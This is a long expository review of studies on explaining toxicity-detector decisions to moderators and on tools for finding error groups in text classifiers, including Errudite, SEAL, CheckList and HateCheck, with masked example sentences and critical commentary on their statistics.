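Wang and colleagues' raters were all crowdworkers. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, note that crowdworkers often change their minds about a post even without new information. They instead had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 English posts.

The moderators saw 800 posts in each of three settings:

- The post alone.
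- The post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke.
- The post with tagged phrases showing how it supposedly broke the rule.

For "[IDENTITY] people are parasites", the general description would be a standard sentence about dehumanising speech against protected groups. The tagged version would mark "[IDENTITY] people" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The team varied the order and rotated the three blocks of posts across the settings, so no setting had an easier set of posts.

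The moderators differed enormously in speed. With the post alone, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. The team therefore fitted a model that allows for each person's usual pace:

time = a + b × E + c × length + u + random variation

Here E is 1 if the moderator saw an explanation and 0 if not, u is how much slower or faster that moderator is than average, and b is the effect of the explanation. For the general descriptions, b was 0.02 seconds with a standard error of 0.32, so they made no detectable difference. For the tagged phrases, it was −1.34 seconds with the same standard error. Moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post, so the tagged phrases reduced the time by 7.4%. Over 800 posts, which take about four hours, a moderator would save 18 minutes.

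Individual results varied widely around the average. With tagged phrases, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 didn't change significantly and three became slower. All three had seen the tagged posts first. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they normally review, so the three may have needed time to get used to them. The order matters less for the overall comparison, because each setting came first about equally often.

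Accuracy neither rose nor fell significantly. Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately included errors to test this. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but had a wrong explanation. The team altered real annotations to make the errors believable. In one acceptable post, the writer quotes the claim that [IDENTITY] people "are scum" and replies "Shut up". The correct annotation marks the reply as a rejection of the claim, but the altered one omits this.

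Even on these two groups of posts, the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. This is reassuring after Wang and colleagues' results, because it suggests that wrong explanations don't easily mislead experienced moderators. They know the policy well, and several said that they still had to read the whole post for context. But the explanations didn't help them catch the detector's errors either. With 25 people judging 80 acceptable posts in each setting, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The team also measured the moderators' accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which is odd because platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as correct.

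The explanations in this experiment came from human annotations and were much better than software could then produce. 80% of the posts had a correct explanation, while the best system available for generating such tags had an F1 of about 53%. Calabrese and colleagues reasonably argued that testing a tool that was wrong half the time would not have shown them how much good explanations help. Newer language models can probably tag posts more accurately, but the 7.4% saving was measured with explanations of human quality. Some moderators complained about inaccuracies even in these explanations.

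In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tagged posts to the other two settings. Most used the tags consistently, whereas 80% looked at the general descriptions only when in doubt and 12% ignored them. Many of the notices in the previous section also contain only a standard sentence about a rule. Authors have different needs from moderators, but they too are unlikely to learn much from a sentence that isn't specific to the post.

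The moderators also said that their uncertainty in normal work usually comes from slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural background. Tags on the post's own words don't explain what those terms and symbols mean or supply the missing background.

### Trusting and feeling informed

Unlike in the Snapchat experiment, speed and preference did not match in *HateBuffer* (2025), which tested a tool that softens hateful comments to protect moderators' well-being. Among people who saw paraphrased comments, 65% agreed that the paraphrasing helped them moderate hate speech, although the tool made them slower.

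Trust is less closely related to accuracy. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar tested whether people trust a classifier more if they can contribute to it. They showed each of 676 Americans one post containing possible hate speech or suicidal thoughts, along with a decision to flag it or not. The decision came from AI, a human moderator or both. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a list of words that indicate a violation, and some could suggest more words for the list. The combinations gave 18 versions of the experiment, with about 38 people in each.

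People who could suggest words trusted the system more, which the researchers attribute to a greater sense of agency. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that people who contributed words trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

This result doesn't show that the extra trust was deserved. Each person saw a single decision about a debatable post, so they couldn't tell whether the system was reliable or whether their suggestions improved it. They were also invited to add words, so a person who thought the classifier already reacted to too many words, as the football fan might, would have had nothing useful to contribute. Molina distinguishes trust from understanding, and told Penn State that a good presentation should encourage some scepticism about AI's weaknesses.

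People may judge a moderation system mostly by whether they agree with its decisions. In *Human vs. Machine*, the moderation company Unitary AI summarizes this research and describes a study in which 100 American Facebook users rated decisions about real posts. Whether they agreed with the outcome influenced their view of its legitimacy more than anything else.

Adding a written explanation to a chart can make people feel they understand a model better. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts, such as a heatmap of a circuit board and a ranking of the factors behind a credit decision. None of the charts concerned toxicity. Each person saw every chart once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the written explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from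 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding.

Nobody tested whether the participants really understood more, or whether the RECAST users who said the tool helped them understand its detector really did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might produce only an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Some of the texts were closer to advertising than explanation. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about the circuit board ended by reporting how much such heatmaps had helped inspectors. A reader could trust the system more after reading that without understanding it any better.

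### Telling people what they missed

Explanations expose errors in some other kinds of work. In the study that GPT-5.6 Sol cited, heatmaps raised circuit-board inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sound and faulty boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Heatmaps help there because a fault on a crowded board is hard to find, whereas an insult in a short comment is usually easy to find.

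But some offensive posts contain no insult, so an explanation can tell the reader something new. *BiasX* (2023), by Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, tested written explanations of the prejudice that a post implies with more than 450 crowdworkers. If a post mentioned locking the car doors in an [IDENTITY] neighbourhood, the explanation might be that it presents [IDENTITY] people as criminals. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, expert-written explanations improved performance by 7.2%, but machine-written ones by only 2.4%. When the model missed the implied prejudice, its explanation could be useless or even harmful.

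This is the best evidence that explanations can improve people's judgements of toxicity. But like the reasons from ToxiShield's coach, these explanations are about the post, not a detector's decision. The benefit from machine-written explanations was also so small that an experiment like Carton and colleagues' would probably not have shown it. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the gap between 2.4% and 7.2% may well have narrowed.

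*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of arguing both sides in an experiment with 450 people. EU law lets users report illegal posts to a platform and requires them to give reasons. Participants went through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. The illegal posts included hate speech, incitement and drug sales. Participants had to choose the law that each illegal post broke and explain why.

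One group had no help. Another had an assistant that highlighted a single law and gave a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. In both groups with an assistant, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. Its mistakes involved laws that were close but incorrect, too broad, or irrelevant.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the correct law more often than people who saw a single suggestion, and their wrong choices were legally closer to the correct one. This advantage was clearest for close and overly broad AI mistakes. People with a single suggestion were faster when the AI was right. But the reasons they wrote were no better than those of people with no help, and sometimes worse.

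This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that presenting both sides makes people less likely to be swayed by a wrong explanation. Sekwenz and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because a single suggestion encourages people to start from the AI's answer instead of comparing the possibilities. The result still calls for caution because, if participants were spread evenly, only about 50 people in each assisted group saw each kind of mistake. Choosing between laws for a clearly illegal post also differs from noticing that a friendly joke is not offensive. A moderator would also have to read arguments about every post, including the many that the detector gets right.

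Another approach is to explain only what the first judgement left out. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to look for such information. They define the value of a set of signals S, given a first judgement Z, as:

value = (expected payoff of the best decision using S and Z) − (expected payoff of the best decision using Z alone)

In a made-up example, a detector flags 100 comments for the word "idiot", of which 60 are offensive and 40 are friendly. If a moderator knows only about the flag, the best policy is to remove all of them, which is right 60 times. But 30 of the friendly comments and 5 of the offensive ones also praise the person. A moderator who restores the comments with praise and removes the others is right 30 + 55 = 85 times. With one point for each correct decision, knowing about the praise adds an average of 0.25 points per comment. Pointing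 out the word "idiot" adds no points, because every comment contains it.

Guo and colleagues tested the method in a preregistered experiment on content moderation, in which each participant worked under every condition. The signals improved participants' decisions. The first judgement came from a particular group of human annotators instead of a detector, so the result may not apply to flagged comments. However, the method could start from a detector's score.

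To learn which signals matter, the model needs a large set of past cases with the first judgements and the correct answers. A moderator's tool that appears to explain one decision would therefore depend on an analysis of many. For example, a developer would have to know that the detector often misjudges insults combined with praise before making the tool mention the word "brilliant".

### Explanations for other purposes

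Explanations can have benefits besides helping people spot errors. Saving a professional moderator 18 minutes in four hours is worthwhile if accuracy stays the same, especially on a large platform that employs many moderators. Tags that most moderators like and use may also make an unpleasant job slightly easier.

Recourse is a stronger argument. The people in these experiments judged other people's posts, and Unitary AI warns that bystanders may react differently from people whose own posts a platform has moderated. Authors already know what they meant, so the football fan can tell without an explanation that the flag is wrong. It therefore hardly matters to them that highlights are bad at revealing mistakes. A highlight on "idiot" could still help them write a better appeal, because they would know to explain that they were teasing a friend.

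An author who isn't sure of the rules is easier to mislead. Someone writing in a second language, for example, might read a confident explanation of why their harmless comment was abusive and decide not to appeal. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the risk is real, although explanations are probably less likely to make people doubt their own intentions than their first impression of a stranger's tweet.

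## Errudite: searching a whole dataset for groups of errors

The RECAST paper mentions Errudite as a tool for testing suspicions about a model's errors. Errudite starts from a whole dataset instead of a single comment. A developer describes a suspected group of errors in a short query, finds every text that matches, and rewrites those texts to see what causes the mistakes. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested it on question answering. They expect it to extend easily to text classification, which would include detecting toxicity, but they didn't try this.

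### Small samples sorted by hand

Researchers usually study errors by reading a sample of a model's mistakes and sorting them into categories. Wu and colleagues looked at ten papers that did this. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, averaging 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

The largest sample came from *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, in which van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) combined several detectors into one. The combined detector produced 1,794 false negatives and 1,581 false positives on Wikipedia comments, and the team read 200 of each. Half of the missed toxic comments contained no common swear word or hateful word, while 60% of the false positives contained swear words.

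The 60% figure doesn't show that swearing confuses the detector, because it doesn't measure how often the detector is wrong about comments with swear words. To work that out, the team would also have had to count the comments with swear words that the detector classified correctly. The paper also doesn't make clear how many comments the 60% describes. The team thought that 53% of the sampled false positives really were toxic, so the detector was arguably right about them and the annotators wrong. For false negatives, the team left such doubtful cases out of the other categories. If it did the same for false positives, the 60% describes about 94 comments instead of 200.

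Sorting errors by hand is still common. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome romance games, also uses manual reading of misclassified posts to look for recurring types of error.

Wu and colleagues propose three principles for doing better:

1. Define the suspected cause so precisely that anyone would get the same group. "Questions longer than 20 words" is better than "long questions".
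2. Apply the definition to the whole dataset, and count the model's successes as well as its failures.
3. Test the cause by changing the text and running the model again.

### Queries and rewrite rules

Errudite's query language has short names for the parts of each example. In question answering, q is the question, c is the passage that contains the answer, g is the correct answer and p(m) is model m's answer. Queries apply functions to these parts. For example, length(q) > 20 finds questions longer than 20 words, and ENT(g) gives the type of thing the correct answer names, such as a person or a date. Developers can join conditions with "and", save the resulting group, and run the same query on another model or dataset.

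A rewrite rule works like search and replace, but it can also refer to grammar. One rule changes "Who" followed by any verb to "What person" followed by the same verb. Errudite applies the rule to every text in a group and shows which of the model's answers change.

### The distractor example

The main example uses BiDAF, a 2016 question-answering model, and a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, John Debney wrote an arrangement in 1996 and Murray Gold wrote one in 2005, but BiDAF answers with Debney. An obvious explanation is that BiDAF correctly identifies the answer as a person, but the other name in the passage leads it to choose the wrong one.

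To test this, Wu and colleagues collected the wrong answers that had the same type as the correct one, in passages containing more than one candidate of that type. They found 192, or 5.7% of the model's errors. A researcher who looked only at errors might reasonably conclude that distractors are a weakness worth fixing. Including the correct answers changes the picture:

| Questions | Answered exactly right |
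|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a person, date or other named item | 80% |
| The passage also contains other items of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the 88%, but this figure is inflated. Every correct answer automatically has the right type, so the last condition removes only wrong answers and accuracy has to rise. Comparing 80% with 79% is fairer and supports the same conclusion, since distractors in the passage make almost no difference.

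They then replaced each distracting answer with the symbol "#" and ran the model again. It got 91 of the 192 questions right (48% by the paper's rounding). For another 56 (29%), it switched to a different wrong answer, nearly always another distractor. For the remaining 45 (23%), it chose the same place in the passage even though the distractor was gone, so something else must have caused those errors.

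The 48% is less convincing than it looks, because removing any wrong answer gives the right one a better chance. A good control would have been to apply the same rule to errors where the model chose the wrong type of answer. If about half of those also became correct, the shared type would explain very little.

A rewrite can also show that an obvious cause is only part of the problem. BiDAF treated "1641-1679" as a single word, so it could not give "1679" as an answer. A rule that put spaces around the dashes changed 13 such cases, but only four became correct.

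### Ten experts and one "easy" group

Wu and colleagues then gave Errudite to ten people who had built question-answering models. In 90-minute sessions, the participants tried to recreate error groups from the original BiDAF paper, which were based on 50 mistakes sorted by hand. One seemingly simple group contained answers with imprecise boundaries, where the model found roughly the right words but included too many or too few.

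The participants' versions of this group contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all the model's errors. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, which gave 22.1%. Another counted answers that overlapped heavily with the correct one, which gave 13.8%. Yet the participants were very confident that they had reproduced the original group, rating the match 4.8 out of 5 on average.

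This is the study's most useful result. If experts can disagree by a factor of three about "imprecise boundaries", they could surely disagree as much about "sarcasm" or "friendly insults". Errudite's written queries let people see when their definitions differ, though they don't make people use the same one.

The evidence that Errudite leads to better discoveries is weaker. When participants explored the model freely, they reported about two findings each, and almost all agreed that the tool made finding them easier. But nobody checked the findings on new data, and no comparison group used ordinary methods. A more persuasive result came from four participants who had suspected that distractors were a problem. Those who built similar groups rejected or revised the idea. Participants rated the query language 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness but rewrite rules only 3.6, and a few worried that edits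 could have side effects.

### An invented example with offensive comments

As an invented example, suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled comments and a detector misclassifies 800 of them. The developer suspects that it wrongly flags profanity that isn't aimed at anyone, such as swearing about a late bus. A query could search for comments that contain a listed profanity but not "you", a person's name or a word for a group of people. It finds 400 comments. Annotators marked all of them as acceptable, but the detector flags 120.

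error rate in the group = 120 / 400 = 30%

error rate elsewhere = 680 / 9,600 = 7.1%

The detector is therefore about four times as likely to be wrong about these comments as about the rest. The query is only an approximation, though, and would miss "You won't believe how [PROFANITY] late this bus is", so the developer should also read some comments just outside the group.

Sorting 50 random errors by hand would be much less useful. The group makes up 15% of all errors, so the developer would expect to see seven or eight examples, but could easily see as few as three or as many as 12, which would put the estimated share anywhere from 6% to 24%. Even a perfect estimate would leave out the 280 comments in the group that the detector got right.

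The sample could also point to the wrong problem. Suppose 4,000 of the comments contain "you" and the detector gets 320 of those wrong. About 20 of the 50 sampled errors would contain "you", far more than would contain untargeted profanity. But the error rate for comments with "you" is 8%, the same as the rate for the whole dataset.

Errudite's own suggestions could make the same mistake. When a user selects some text, Errudite suggests related queries and ranks them by this score:

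score = error rate / |share of the dataset − 0.5|

The formula favours groups that cover about half of the data. The profanity group would score 0.30 / 0.46 = 0.65 and the "you" group 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80, so Errudite would rank the ordinary "you" group above the profanity group, which is the real problem. A developer looking for mistakes on text in a minority dialect should probably ignore this ranking.

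To test whether profanity causes the mistakes, the developer deletes it from the 120 wrongly flagged comments and scores them again. Suppose 90 are no longer flagged. As a control, the developer deletes a random ordinary word from each original comment instead, and only 10 are no longer flagged. The profanity then seems to cause most of the mistakes, but at least 30 comments need another explanation. A RECAST user can run the same test on one comment, but wouldn't learn how often it gives the same result.

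Deleting profanity is a fair test here because the comments were already acceptable. In a group of real insults, the deletion might make a comment acceptable, and the detector's prediction should then change.

The developer could now add more harmless swearing to the training data, retrain the detector and run the saved query on new comments. They should also count how many abusive comments with profanity the new version misses, because false positives would fall even if the detector had only learned to ignore swear words.

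### The cost of finding out

Someone has to label the 10,000 comments before a developer can search them for groups of errors. Three annotators per comment would make 30,000 judgements, and van Aken and colleagues' doubts about their labels suggest that many could be questionable. Without labels, a developer can see which decisions change after a rewrite but can't calculate an error rate.

The developer also needs to know the query language and have a suspicion worth testing. According to its code page, Errudite requires Python 3.6, a version of the programming language that stopped receiving security updates in 2021, and its graphical interface works only for answering questions about text or images. For other tasks, developers have to write code in notebooks, without the automatic suggestions. Copying the method would probably be easier today than using the tool.

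### Tools that propose the groups

Three tools from 2022 search for error groups without the developer having to suspect one first. Their tests covered topics such as product reviews and customer requests, so the results are also only indirect evidence about offensive language.

iSEA searches for words associated with mistakes. Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, object that Errudite makes users learn a new language and form hypotheses in advance. Their tool first trains a simple model to predict which texts the main model will get wrong, and uses it to narrow thousands of words and phrases down to fewer than 500. It then measures the error rate for texts containing each word or combination of words. It reports groups that have an above-average error rate and cover at least 5% of the data, along with a test of statistical significance.

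In one demonstration, iSEA showed that a tweet sentiment model associated the word "isis" with negative sentiment, even in neutral news reports. A toxicity detector could easily make the same kind of mistake.

But iSEA's automatic search would miss the invented profanity group. The group covers only 4% of the comments, and its definition depends on words being absent. iSEA excludes such rules because they are hard to interpret. Searching so many words also produces false alarms. Even if errors were random, testing 500 words at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 25 as significant. The three engineers Yuan and colleagues interviewed could complete an analysis with the tool, but one had trouble interpreting rules based on prepositions.

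*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) takes the 1% or 2% of texts with the highest loss, the penalty for a confident wrong answer, and groups those that the model represents similarly. GPT-3 names each group, and *SEAL* then measures the model's accuracy on every text in the dataset that fits the name. This last step follows Errudite's second principle.

The evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. On a set of Yelp reviews where overall accuracy was 95%, the model got 90% of 574 club reviews right, so it made about twice as many mistakes as expected in a fairly large group. Accuracy on reviews of waterfront businesses was only 72%, but that figure comes from three mistakes in 11 reviews. The search also picks groups because they contain bad errors and then measures them on the same data, which exaggerates their error rates. GPT-3 also gave large groups useless names, such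 as "customer reviews of products", until the team split them up.

Azimuth, from the software company ServiceNow, uses a fixed list of "smart tags" for properties such as a missing verb or an unusually short sentence. In *Azimuth*, Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2022) tried it on a model that sorts customer requests into 150 types. The model was 94% accurate overall but about 10% worse on requests without a verb. Typing errors changed its answer about a quarter of the time. Fixed tags save developers from inventing their own, but they cover only problems that the tool's makers anticipated. The makers acknowledge that their approach doesn't explicitly look for harmful bias, which is a serious gap for anyone testing an offensive-language detector.

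SEAL and Azimuth uncovered mislabelled examples, and two of the engineers who tried iSEA also suspected labelling errors. Finding such errors may be the most dependable benefit of these tools. Before changing a detector to fix a group of errors, a developer should check whether the labels are wrong instead.

### Whether the proposed groups are real

A convincing group of errors can give a false impression of the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in photos. Each student looked at 12 sets of images and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. The sets came from two group-finding tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and checked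 whether the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on them.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

When a group looked more coherent, a student's description of it was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. In 75% of cases, at least one of the three students who saw a group described it differently.

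Johnson and colleagues explain that the tools look for similar images that the model got wrong, so they can pick out the few failures from a category the model usually handles correctly. In the same way, a tool could show a developer 20 wrongly flagged comments about football. These would look like an obvious group, even if the detector had correctly passed thousands of others on the same topic.

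Some later methods still aim for coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for groups with unusually high error that are as coherent as possible, so that they are easier to interpret. This is a sensible way to list suspected problems, but a developer still has to check them on new examples.

Researchers can also test a tool by giving it data with known patterns of error. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, did this with PREMISE, which searches for combinations of words that distinguish a model's mistakes from its correct answers. PREMISE keeps a pattern only if it shortens the description of the data, even after counting the pattern's own length, so it is less likely to report coincidences. It recovered the known patterns even when the data was highly imbalanced,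 which is good evidence that it can find real groups of errors when particular words define them.

### Language models as analysts

Newer detectors still have error groups. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) measured how accurately several models recognised toxicity in texts about different social groups, and found that accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used identity swaps to compare how four language models judge abuse of different groups. All four had more than 95% balanced accuracy on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written tests, but they showed the same error pattern that researchers found in 2021 in older detectors, which misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other protected groups.

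Language models can also help find such groups. *HiBug2* (2025) has a model tag images with their properties, then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. The same approach could work for comments, because a language model is much better than a word list at detecting whether profanity is aimed at someone.

However, small tagging errors matter when a group is rare. Suppose a language model correctly tags 95% of the 400 comments with untargeted profanity but wrongly tags 5% of the other 9,600. The group would then contain 380 comments that belong in it and 480 that don't. If the tagging errors were unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the developer would measure an error rate of 17% for the group instead of 30%.

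In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the amount of human tagging. A person tags whether a comment belongs to a group, the method updates its predictions, and the person then tags a comment whose prediction is uncertain. They tested the method on Jigsaw's toxicity data, using Llama 3.1's internal representations of the comments. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 tagged comments out of a possible 12,504.

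That would save a lot of work, but 85.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is, since always answering "no" is also fairly accurate for a rare group. The experiment measured how well the method recognised members of groups that people had already defined, so it doesn't show that the method can discover a new weakness in a detector.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for most of the analysis. The model reads each failed answer, identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then combines the labels into categories. It produced 17 categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element", from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

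This makes it possible to sort far more than 50 errors, but it covers only failures, which is the problem Errudite was meant to solve. A developer could learn that 15% of errors involve profanity without finding out how often the detector handles profanity correctly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out many classification tasks because a bare label gives the analyst too little information. Most offensive-language detectors produce only a label or a score.

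There is also good reason to doubt categories that a language model assigns. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a model sort other models' mistakes on maths problems, and asked native speakers of 11 languages to check 179 of its judgements. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

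A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement between the model's and the speakers' judgments was almost perfect on whether an answer was correct (0.932), but barely above chance on whether a mistake belonged to the main category (0.093). In that category, a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

The order in which the program checked the categories also mattered, since half the mistakes fitted more than one. Depending on the order, the main category accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of the mistakes. Toxicity errors would surely overlap too, because a wrongly flagged comment can contain slang, profanity and a joke at once.

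When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions that the human reviewers had received, its agreement with a second set of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 agreement between the two sets of reviewers. A developer could run a similar check by having two people and a language model tag the same few hundred comments before using the model's tags to calculate error rates.

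## HateCheck: purpose-written tests for hate speech detectors

Errudite can measure errors only on comments that a dataset already contains. If only four of a developer's 10,000 labelled comments quote an insult to condemn it, they are too few to show how well the detector handles such comments. The developer could instead write more examples and use them as a functional test, which is a set of purpose-written examples with known labels that checks one ability of a detector. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 of these tests for hate speech. Perspective API caught nearly all of the openly hateful sentences, but it also flagged most of the sentences that condemned or denied hatred.

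### Testing a model like ordinary software

Software testers often treat a program as a black box. They give it inputs and check whether the outputs are right, without reading the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach to language models and called the method CheckList. A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as coping with negation or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

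- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. A model that judges sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant. Replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should leave the answer unchanged.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to the complaint should not make its score more positive.

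Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled texts, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after changing a text. Testers can use templates to generate many sentences. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, so five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns give 1,000 sentences.

The tests revealed failures that ordinary accuracy scores had not shown. Two research models correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, but they failed simple negation tests. Three commercial services misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

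Ribeiro and colleagues also had 18 people spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. People without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of examples per test from five to 198 but added less than one bug, so most of the benefit seems to have come from being reminded what to test. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

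### From interviews to test sentences

A good list of abilities is therefore valuable, and developers may not be the best people to write one. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that work on online hate. Most of the organisations monitored and reported hateful posts. The vast majority of interviewees had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Among other things, the researchers asked them what they had seen moderation systems get wrong.

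The interviewees' most common concern was counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech. One interviewee said that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system flags the quotation. HateCheck has one test for replies that quote hate speech and another for replies that refer to it without quoting. Another interviewee had noticed that people avoid legal trouble by phrasing threats as general opinions, so HateCheck tests sentences such as "We should get rid of [IDENTITY] once and for all." Others described three problems that also became tests: abusers adding spaces inside words, abusers replacing letters with numbers, and LGBT people losing posts in which they used a reclaimed slur about themselves.

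HateCheck is a better route from affected people to developers than RECAST's complaint form, because it turns complaints into tests that developers can run repeatedly. However, the lead author wrote most of the test sentences and two colleagues reviewed them, while the interviewees didn't write or label any. For reclaimed slurs, the team asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the examples were realistic. NGO staff also see one side of the problem, and someone whose joke a platform removed might have suggested different tests.

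HateCheck tests 29 abilities, chosen from an initial list of 59. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. Each harmless sentence is paired with a hateful one that differs from it as little as possible, such as "I love [IDENTITY]" and "I hate [IDENTITY]". A detector that reacts only to the group's name will classify both the same way.

Most of the sentences came from 460 templates, which the team filled with slurs or with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The team wrote another 406 sentences individually, for a total of 3,901 cases. Five of ten trained annotators labelled each case, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of cases. The team removed the other 22 cases, along with every case from the same templates, so that each group lost the same number of sentences.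 That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not.

### What Perspective got wrong in 2020

In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, which Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. They counted a text as hateful if Perspective's "identity attack" score was above 50%. They also tested SiftNinja, a commercial detector from Two Hat, and two BERT models that they had trained on tweets. The table gives the share of cases that Perspective and SiftNinja classified correctly.

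| Test | Right answer | Cases | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expressions of hate | Hateful | 140 | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 140 | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Profanity without hate | Not hateful | 100 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 133 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | Not hateful | 173 | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 81 | 28.4% | 18.5% |
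| Praise for a group | Not hateful | 189 | 54.0% | 100.0% |

The 3.8% for negated hate means that Perspective correctly passed five of 133 sentences like "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" and flagged the other 128. As the NGO staff had feared, it also flagged 146 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

SiftNinja missed 91% of all the hateful sentences, so its 96.2% on negated hate is misleading. A program that never flagged anything would score 100% on all 11 tests of harmless sentences. The overall score can instead favor programs that flag too much. A program that flagged everything would be right in 68.8% of cases, more than both BERT models (63.2% and 60.2%) and not far below Perspective (76.6%).

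The tests are therefore most informative in pairs. Perspective did well on profanity both with and without hate, so it wasn't just reacting to swear words. It caught every direct threat against a group, but it also flagged nearly all the negated statements. Adding "No" evidently wasn't enough to bring the score below 50%.

Even the score on a single test can hide a pattern. Perspective scored 28.4% on reclaimed slurs because it failed all 51 sentences containing one of three slurs and passed 23 of the 30 containing one of the other two. A different choice of slurs could have produced a score anywhere from very low to fairly high. Most tests are also less varied than their number of cases suggests, since one template supplies nearly the same sentence for seven groups.

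HateCheck can't identify the cause of a failure, although comparing models gives some clues. The two BERT models had the same design but different training tweets. One correctly classified only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups. The second model did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37%. This difference points to the training data. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding more negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech to it. A developer who did this would need newly written sentences for the next test, because a detector could learn HateCheck's phrasing without learning how negation works.

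### Friendly swearing in RECAST and HateCheck

One participant found that RECAST's detector scored an affectionate sentence with a swear word as 100% toxic. This seems to contradict HateCheck's results, in which Perspective correctly classified 98 of 100 sentences with harmless profanity, and the two BERT models got 99 and 100 right.

Most of the contradiction comes from a difference in labels. Wright and colleagues trained their detector on the broad "toxic" label in Jigsaw's competition data, which also covers obscene comments. "Identity attack" covers only negative or hateful comments about someone's identity. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multilingual HateCheck* that Perspective's toxicity score is a much broader measure that includes profanity. Swearing about a late bus could therefore get a high toxicity score and a low identity-attack score, and both would fit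 their labels. The 98% does not show that a site filtering comments by Perspective's toxicity score would let friendly swearing through.

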